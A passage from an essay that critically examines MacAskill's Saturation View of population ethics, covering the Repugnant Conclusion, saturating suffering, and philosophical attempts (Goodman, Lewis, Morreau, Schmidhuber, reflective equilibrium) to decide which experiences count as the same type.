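The Saturation View's treatment of barely good lives also depends on low-welfare confinement, the assumption that the best world made entirely of barely positive experiences is worth less than the best world made entirely of better ones. Forethought needs this assumption to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough number of barely good lives outweighs a population of much better ones.

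The usual argument for that conclusion is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. The first step takes a population of excellent lives, makes everyone in it better off, and adds many barely good lives, which seems to be an improvement. The second step replaces the result with an equally large population with higher average welfare and no inequality, but in which everyone's life is barely worth living. That also seems to be an improvement, so the final world should be better than the first.

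In the nine-cell model, MacAskill begins with 10⁴⁹ excellent lives of each outer type, which brings the total value very close to 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ lives with a welfare of 0.001 increases the value of the central cell and so raises the total a little. If everyone then moves to a low level of welfare, all the lives end up in the central cell and the total falls below 1. He therefore accepts the levelling principle only for changes that keep each life's type fixed, which rules out this last step. He also notes that Parfit described his repugnant world as one of Muzak and potatoes, which has little diversity.

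Since experiences in the central cell can contribute at most 1 in total, a single edge-type experience with a welfare of only 1.2 is at least as good as any number of faint ones. The possible total also jumps at a welfare of 0.01. Experiences just below that level can never reach a total of 1, but enough experiences exactly at that level can approach 9. The full theory can avoid the jump if reach, or the range of available types, grows gradually with welfare.

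Giving faint experiences a short reach doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if they can be of any type. Suppose each one covers only 0.0001 of the circle. Then 10,000 types can cover the whole circle, and with enough copies of each, the value approaches 1. A commenter on Forethought's replies likewise says that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every type allows low welfare. The theory therefore has to restrict which types can be faint, how densely they can fill the landscape, or how much value their regions can hold.

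Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's announcement, calls this restriction an ad hoc patch. He thinks barely good lives could just as plausibly be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill has two defences. The first is that the landscape expresses judgements about value. If a vast world of barely good lives seems far worse than a smaller excellent one, then whatever variety the vast world contains isn't worth much, and the landscape should reflect this. He adds that a future with no wonderful experiences seems to involve a terrible loss, even apart from any loss of welfare. But like sizes chosen for their results, this defence can't persuade someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion.

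The second defence appeals to similarity. Barely positive welfare covers a tiny range of levels, so barely positive experiences may also cover a small part of the landscape. This argument is hard to reconcile with leaving welfare out of the type, because even a narrow range of levels could include every type. MacAskill's other argument is better. He says that a bicycle ride can be almost neutral but a flash of creative insight or an appreciation of the sublime can't, and he sees no reason to think that many types exist only in barely positive forms.

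If he is right, faint experiences cover less of the landscape than better ones do, but perhaps not much less. Suppose they can cover nine-tenths of it. Low-welfare confinement still holds, because 0.9 is less than 1, but a huge world of faint experiences would be better than any excellent world with a value below 0.9.

This matters because real populations may be far below the maximum. Another commenter compares 10⁷ extremely good lives with 10²⁰ distinct lives barely worth living, and suspects that the larger population would come out better. Suppose ten billion people each have a million excellent experiences, and each experience can add at most one part in 10²⁴ of the maximum total value. Together they can add at most a hundred-millionth of it. To guarantee that no number of faint experiences could be better, MacAskill would have to limit their combined value to less than that. With a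 higher limit, the theory rejects the Repugnant Conclusion for some excellent populations but may still accept it for one like ours.

Lives whose great joys and terrible pains almost cancel out raise a different problem. Their individual experiences aren't faint, so confinement doesn't apply to them. Forethought accepts that if the theory counts experiences rather than lives, enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than an excellent population. MacAskill doesn't find this repugnant, and he is commissioning research on what most people think.

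A commenter on Forethought's announcement argues that such lives could be complex enough that every experience in them was unique, so their value would add up without limit. The cap on total value prevents this, however many distinct types there are. Treating good and bad symmetrically adds another restriction. If joys and pains are equally varied and joy exceeds pain by 1 per cent everywhere, the curve x/(1 + x) never gives such a world more than about 0.25 per cent of the maximum. As the population grows further, the value of joy and the disvalue of pain both approach their caps, and the net value falls towards zero.

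The result is very different if the joys are varied and the pains are all alike. On the circle, the joys can approach a value of 1, while the pains can subtract at most 0.01. So a vast population of rollercoaster lives can be excellent or almost worthless depending on how varied their suffering is, even if the balance of joy and pain in each life is the same.

### Suffering

MacAskill regards highly negative worlds as the strongest objection to his theory. If suffering saturates, adding more of one kind makes almost no difference once enough of it exists. Suppose the circle already contains 1,000 units of one kind of torture. Any further amount of that torture, however large, lowers the world's value by less than 0.00001. A new pleasure with a welfare of 0.002, in a region with no good experiences, raises it by about 0.00002. Creating this pleasure along with a billion more units of the same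 torture would therefore make the world better.

Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's announcement, points out that torture is no less bad for the victim because someone else has already suffered in the same way. MacAskill replies that any theory with a lower limit on value has similar implications if it also tells people to maximise expected value. In his example, someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. They can do nothing, or choose an option that adds one barely good life if the universe is otherwise empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If existing suffering has brought value close enough to its lower limit, the second option has the higher expected value.

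This means that extra suffering can count for very little under any theory with a lower limit, but it doesn't make the result easier to accept. A nearly straight curve and an astronomically low limit would confine the result to worlds with vast numbers of near-copies, where MacAskill thinks our intuitions may be unreliable. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also relies on enormous populations. If cases of that size count against total utilitarianism, they should count against the Saturation View too.

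One alternative caps the value of good experiences but lets suffering add up without limit. Extra torture would then always count in full, but a tiny probability of enough suffering could outweigh the near-certainty of a utopia. Enough barely bad lives would also be worse than any given amount of intense suffering, even if a far greater number of blissful lives accompanied them. The Cosmos Institute finds neither option acceptable, because a limit on suffering can make a trillion tortured lives count about the same as a billion, while having no limit lets tiny risks of immense suffering dominate every decision.

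Forethought also considers setting the limit on how bad outcomes can be further from zero than the limit on how good they can be. Additional suffering could still count for too little, but no amount of happiness could outweigh a sufficiently large and diverse population of suffering lives. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a fault.

Treating bad experiences like good ones also makes varied suffering worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill compares a hell where everyone suffers a different torture with one where everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. His intuitions are mixed, but he leans slightly towards thinking the varied hell is worse. On the circle, however, varied suffering is about 91 times worse. A thousand units of suffering are worth about −0.01 if they all come from one torture and −0.91 if they are evenly spread.

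Forethought's reply to critics offers a possible solution, in which there are many types of good experience but only one type of bad. In the formula, every bad experience then affects the whole landscape. Suppose each one contributes a hundredth of its welfare at every point on the circle, which keeps its total intensity the same as before. A thousand units of suffering are then worth −0.91, whether they come from one torture or many.

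This version deals much better with worlds that combine varied joy and uniform misery. Suppose a world has 1,000 units of joy spread evenly around the circle and a million units of one type of torture. If bad experiences count as many types, the world's value is about 0.90, close to the best possible, although it has a thousand times as much suffering as joy. If they all count as one type, its value is about −0.09.

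But all suffering now counts toward the same diminishing returns. With many types, a new kind of torture counts in full even if another kind is already common. With only one type, the first unit of suffering lowers the value by 0.0099, but after 1,000 units, another unit of any kind lowers it by only about 0.00008. The discount on repeating the same torture is now much smaller, but it also applies to victims whose suffering is unlike any that came before.

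## What could settle which outcomes are of the same kind

Forethought can treat suffering as one type or many, and a metric can place two background colours close together or far apart. These choices greatly change how good a world is, and so far they have rested only on somebody's decision. A better basis must not depend on the value judgements it is meant to support. It must also group trivial variants, such as the hundred background colours, while keeping music and mathematics apart, even when an optimizer searches for exceptions.

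### Sameness in value

The strict standard of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, on which objects of one type are equally good and interchangeable in any whole, looks promising because it mentions only value, but it gives no reason to choose one list of types over another. Take two experiences that each contain 1 unit of good and differ only in background colour, one blue and one red, and suppose the planner adds up the square roots of the total good in each type. If the list has one type for both colours, two blue experiences are worth about 1.41, and so are a blue and a red. Swapping a red for a blue doesn't change the value, so the standard counts them as one type, as the list does. If the list has a type for each colour, two blues are still worth about 1.41, but a blue and a red are worth 2. The swap now changes the value, so the standard counts them as two types, which again matches the list.

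Under the principle that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence, replacing an object with one that is at least as good leaves any whole at least as good as before. If a song and a proof are equally good, then by Independence we can swap them anywhere without loss, so they count as one type. The standard can therefore separate equally good things only if Independence fails, which means that the value of adding something already depends on what else is there. Diminishing returns for each type have this effect, but we need the list of types before we can apply them.

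This circularity is not a fault in the definition, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use it to study how values compare, not to discover types. Someone could also avoid the circle by judging combinations as wholes, without a rule. If they think a blue and a red experience together are no better than two blue ones, that is some evidence that colour doesn't matter. But they still rely on a judgement about value rather than on a list or definition.

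John Broome faced a similar problem about rational choice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, which rational preferences are not supposed to be. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If staying at home counts as a different outcome when it is cowardly, the circle disappears.

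But anyone can split outcomes this way. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. If every such split is legitimate, no preferences can be circular, and the requirement to avoid circular preferences rules nothing out. Similarly, if every token is its own type, returns never diminish, because no type has more than one token.

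Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. This works well for the colours, because it is hard to see why anyone should prefer blue to red in the background, but less well for music and mathematics. If a concert and a proof are equally good, a planner who cares only about goodness has to be indifferent between them, so the principle gives her no reason to distinguish them. She could ask instead whether it is rational to prefer a concert and a proof to two concerts, but she wanted a list of types in order to answer that question.

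Filipović argues that Broome's approach is circular even in the cases Broome discusses. Suppose Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this justifies a preference, we need to know whether the silliness changes the value of staying at home. But that, he argues, depends on whether Maurice can rationally treat an evening at home after refusing as different from one without the refusal. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that requirements of rationality hold only within particular domains. A list of types could be limited in the same way. A committee that funds concerts and mathematics departments can use a list made for that purpose, but an optimizer that invents new experiences will soon be outside any domain its designers had in mind.

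### Counting what two things share

If judgements of value can't settle the types without circularity, perhaps facts about resemblance can. But counting the properties that two things share, the obvious measure of resemblance, fails. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that by such a count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, a result he called the theorem of the ugly duckling.

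If every possible class of objects stands for a property, then a concert, the same concert with a different background colour, and a proof give eight classes: one empty, three with a single object, three with a pair, and one with all three. The two concerts share exactly two classes, their own pair and the class of all three. Each concert also shares exactly two classes with the proof. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so adding more objects doesn't make any pair more alike than another by this count.

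Goodman (1972) gives the same argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, but leaves out the empty class. The natural reply is that most of these classes are not real properties, or at least not important ones, but if we weight the classes by importance, the weights alone determine which pair is most similar, because every pair shares the same number of classes. If we give the class containing just the two concerts a weight of 10 and every other class a weight of 1, the concerts have a similarity of 11 to each other and 2 to the proof. If we instead give the weight of 10 to the class containing just one concert and the proof, those two become the most similar pair.

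Goodman thinks importance is too unstable to supply the weights, and he concludes that similarity is "as undependable as indispensable". Someone watching suitcases at an airport may group them by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination. A glass of water looks more like a glass of hydrochloric acid than like a glass of water with red dye in it, but a thirsty person should group it with the dyed water.

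He also holds that we sort performances by whether they comply with a score, not by how alike they are, so two performances can sound very different and still be of the same symphony. This works because a composer has already written down which features matter, but a planner's list of types has no equivalent of the score.

Another of Goodman's examples, which matters for rules that use degrees of similarity, has three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Suppose three other discs are all half red, with blue, yellow and green as their second colours. Each pair of these also shares one colour, so the ecologists' measure, which depends only on similarities between pairs, gives both sets the same score, even though the first contains three colours and the second contains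 four. Forethought's formula can tell the sets apart, but only because somebody has already decided that colours are the points of the landscape. The formula adds up what reaches each point, so if each disc sends one unit to each of its colours, and the curve is x/(1 + x), the first set scores 2 and the second 2.25.

### Properties that carve nature at its joints

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known reply to such worries in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He agreed that any class of things, however jumbled, corresponds to a property. But he held that a small minority of properties are natural, and that things resemble each other when they share one of these. Mass and electric charge are the usual examples. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply we can define them from the perfectly natural ones. On this view, Watanabe's proof counts every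 class equally when most should not count toward resemblance at all.

Natural properties pass the test of independence, because nobody chose mass or charge to support a theory of value. But they are much worse at excluding trivial variants. A digital mind running on copper circuits and an exact copy running on gold ones differ in natural properties throughout, but they may have the same experiences. Two brains that differ only in a few connections may be physically almost alike even though one person is grieving and the other is delighted. An optimizer rewarded for differences in natural properties would not need to create new experiences, since it could repeat the best one on every suitable material it could find.

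A defender of this approach could look for natural properties of experience instead, such as loudness, warmth or sadness. Some similarities of this sort seem hard to deny. Most people would agree that blue is more like purple than like yellow, and that this isn't true just because someone decided it. Goodman has doubts even about similarities like these. Middle C is closest in frequency to its neighbours on the keyboard, but it may sound more like the C an octave above. A planner who had settled how similar two experiences were in sadness, loudness and complexity would also still have to combine these similarities into a single distance.

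### Why the respects don't add up

Morreau (2010) argues in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* that there is no good way to combine resemblances in different respects. He borrows an example from John Maynard Keynes. A book bound in red morocco is like one in blue morocco because the leather is the same, and like one in red calf because the colour is the same. Keynes thought there might be no fact about which resemblance is greater.

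One way to avoid weighing is to go by the majority of respects. Suppose we want to know what is most like a certain concert, and we compare an opera, a film and a football match in three respects:

| Respect | Most like the concert | Next | Least like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Opera | Film | Match |
| Senses involved | Film | Match | Opera |
| Complexity | Match | Opera | Film |

In two respects out of three, the opera is more like the concert than the film is. The film is more like the concert than the match is in two out of three, and the match is more like it than the opera is in two out of three. Ranking them by majority therefore puts the opera above the film, the film above the match, and the match above the opera. This is Condorcet's paradox of voting, with respects of similarity in place of voters.

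We could instead rank the respects by importance and use the less important ones only to break ties. The most important respect is then what Morreau calls a dictator. If that respect is emotional tone, and the opera is even slightly closer than the match in emotional tone, then the opera counts as closer overall, however much the match is closer in other respects. An optimizer could exploit this easily by making small changes in that one respect and leaving the rest of the experience unchanged.

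Morreau shows that these failures don't come only from a poor choice of method. He adapts a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no reasonable voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking. Suppose we want a complete and consistent ranking of things by overall similarity, whatever their similarities in particular respects. We also require that something at least as similar in every respect be at least as similar overall, and that the comparison between any two things depend only on how similar those two are in each respect. Then one respect has to be a dictator, meaning that if the opera is ahead in that respect, it can never be behind overall.

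The theorem holds when we know only the order of similarities, and also when each respect of similarity is measured on an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If the opera scores 2 for emotional likeness to the concert and the match scores 1, we can change the unit and the zero so that the scores become 500 and 1. So when only two things are being compared, such a scale tells us only which of them scores higher.

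The theorem doesn't apply to Forethought's metric because the metric uses more information than this. Suppose the opera differs from the concert by 1 unit in emotional tone and 4 in complexity, while the match differs by 3 and 1. If we add the differences, the match is closer to the concert, at a distance of 4 to the opera's 5. If emotional tone counts double, the opera is closer, at 6 to the match's 7. A planner who adds differences therefore has to know how large a difference in complexity counts as much as a given difference in emotional tone. Morreau doubts that such exchange rates exist in most cases. He asks how much closer to your temperature someone would have to be to make up for becoming a little less like you in weight.

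He suggests looking to the type of scale for a solution, and there is one. Difference arguably has a natural zero, since an exact copy differs by nothing. We can then multiply the differences instead of adding them, which gives 4 for the opera and 3 for the match. If we double every number for emotional tone, these become 8 and 6, so the match stays closer and we need no exchange rate. But multiplication has the same weakness as the geometric mean. A concert and a proof with exactly the same emotional tone would be at a distance of zero, so they would count as copies.

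### Differences that teach something

A different approach is to count something as new only if there is something to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this view in "Complex Novelty", a 2008 essay on whether a very long life would run out of things worth doing. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has carved more than 160,000. Each leg is another object, but he must have had very little left to learn about carving them long before the last one.

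The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has made a related idea precise. A learner that finds a pattern in its observations can store them in fewer bits. Schmidhuber calls this saving compression progress, and proposes it both as a reward for curious machines and as an account of what people find interesting. Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to store each of twenty pieces of music, or 20,000 in all. She then notices that the pieces share a form. Describing the form takes 500 bits, and each piece then needs only 700 more. The total falls to 14,500, so her progress is 5,500 bits.

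This handles many trivial variants without a list. An exact repeat teaches the listener nothing. Random noise differs every time but contains no pattern, so she can never store it in fewer bits. The background colours teach her a little at first, but after a few she has nothing left to learn from them. The definition of progress also doesn't mention value, so it doesn't assume the answer.

But it does require a learner, and the result depends on who that is. If each person's own learning counts, a million copies of one mathematician who each discover the same proof have all learned something, and the best world may again consist of copies. If only what is new to the whole civilisation counts, nobody's first love adds much, because people have known about love for a long time. If the learner is a far superior intelligence, it might see all human lives as minor variations on a few themes. Yudkowsky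 saw part of this problem. The faster someone learns, the more challenges look alike to them, although a cleverer mind can also understand insights it couldn't before.

An optimizer could exploit the measure by wiping a learner's memory and teaching the same lesson again. It could also produce an endless series of coded messages, each of which looks like noise until the learner finds its short key. Finding each key counts as real progress by Schmidhuber's definition, but a civilisation that only broke pointless codes would hardly be varied. Many good things also teach us almost nothing. An evening with an old friend and an afternoon in the sun seem to be different kinds of good, even for someone who has learned all there is to learn from both.

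### How people divide things up

Watching what people choose may not settle which outcomes are of the same kind, because economists and psychologists have found that people tend to spread their choices across whatever groups they happen to see. If someone regularly mixes music with mathematics but doesn't bother to mix background colours, they may think of music and mathematics as different kinds and of all background colours as one kind, or they may just be following the way the options were grouped.

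Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler (2001) asked university employees to divide their retirement savings between two funds. For one group, the funds were stocks and bonds. For another, they were stocks and a fund that was half stocks and half bonds, and for a third, bonds and the half-and-half fund.

| Funds on offer | Share in stocks if people split evenly | Average share people put in stocks |
|---|---|---|
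| Stocks, bonds | 50% | 54% |
| Stocks, mixed fund | 75% | 73% |
| Bonds, mixed fund | 25% | 35% |

Someone who wanted 54 per cent in stocks could have got that from the first two menus, and 50 per cent from the third. Instead, the averages stayed fairly close to an even split between the two options on the form. Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb (2005) found a similar tendency when they kept the options the same and changed only how they grouped them. For instance, people tended to vary the grape when a wine list was sorted by grape, and the region when it was sorted by region.

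Suppose a program tried to learn values from the savings choices, assuming that people maximise a weighted sum of logarithms. Spending is then proportional to weight, so the program would give stocks a weight of 54 per cent in the first group, 73 per cent in the second and 35 per cent in the third. These weights would mostly reflect how the experimenters designed the menus. An optimizer that could also design the menus could produce evidence for any list.

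The effect has limits. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang (2006) examined the records of more than half a million people in American retirement plans. Most used only three or four funds, however many their plan offered, and the share they put into stocks depended little on how many of the offered funds were stock funds. But they tended to divide their money evenly among the funds they picked. Savings are also a special case, because someone who knows little about investing may split evenly as a hedge, or treat the plan's list of funds as advice. Neither reason would apply to someone who was sure that two kinds of music were both excellent.

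Researchers could reduce the influence of the menu by grouping the options at random and keeping only the distinctions that people make under every grouping. They could also ask people directly which experiences are alike. Goodman allows that when several laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of colours or tones, such a map deserves to be a standard measure of similarity. He adds that these maps create a measure more than they reflect one, since people then adjust their ordinary judgements to fit it. That may be acceptable for colours, but researchers cannot test anyone on experiences that no human has had, which are the ones an optimizer would be most likely to invent.

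### Fitting the types to considered judgements

If nothing independent settles the types, we can choose them so that the whole theory fits what we believe on reflection. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium. We start with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and when they conflict we revise whichever we trust less, until they agree. Forethought relies on this method for the Saturation View's metric and measure.

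Morreau accepts that some questions can be settled by something like stipulation. When enthusiasts rebuild the sports car in which James Dean died, they may have to decide how many original parts it needs to count as the same car, and he is content to let them choose the number. But he thinks nobody can stipulate whether a person in some other possible world is you. Someone who thinks value is a matter of fact will say that the worth of a future is at least as unsuitable for stipulation, but those who think ethics consists of organising our judgements may see no option except to stipulate it.

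The method fails the test of independence, since it uses judgements about value to fix the types. It is less clear that this makes the method empty, because distances have to obey certain rules. For example, the direct distance between two points can't exceed the length of any route through a third. If a theorist says that A differs from B by at most 0.002, and B from C by at most 0.002, then A and C differ by at most 0.004. On the circle where each experience reached 0.005 in either direction, A and C would have to overlap heavily. A theorist who wanted them to be completely different would have to take back one of the earlier judgements.

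But such rules still leave a theorist a lot of freedom. A thousand types have 499,500 distances between them, and even careful thought about a few hundred cases will fix most of these only loosely. The theorist can also adjust the sizes, the reach and the caps to avoid an awkward result. With so many adjustable quantities, a theory's agreement with the theorist's intuitions is weak evidence for it.

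The Cosmos Institute argues that such a function delivers whatever the theorist wants, and it also objects to who gets to shape it. In ordinary life, it argues, people settle what is worth wanting by making their case, hearing objections and sometimes giving up. The answer has authority because it survived that process, which a formula built on the settled intuitions of a philosopher and his collaborators has not been through. This is slightly unfair to MacAskill, who published an early draft, invited objections and answered some of them. It is a better argument against anyone who would give the finished metric to an optimizer and ignore further objections.

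The Cosmos Institute's charge could be tested. One group could fix the distances, sizes and reach using one set of cases, and a second group, without seeing the result, could judge worlds the first group had never considered. If the theory predicted those judgements, it would have captured more than its authors' wishes, but the Cosmos Institute would be right if each new case required another adjustment. Even a successful test would cover only worlds that people can imagine well enough to judge, and nothing would confine an optimizer's search for the highest score to those worlds.
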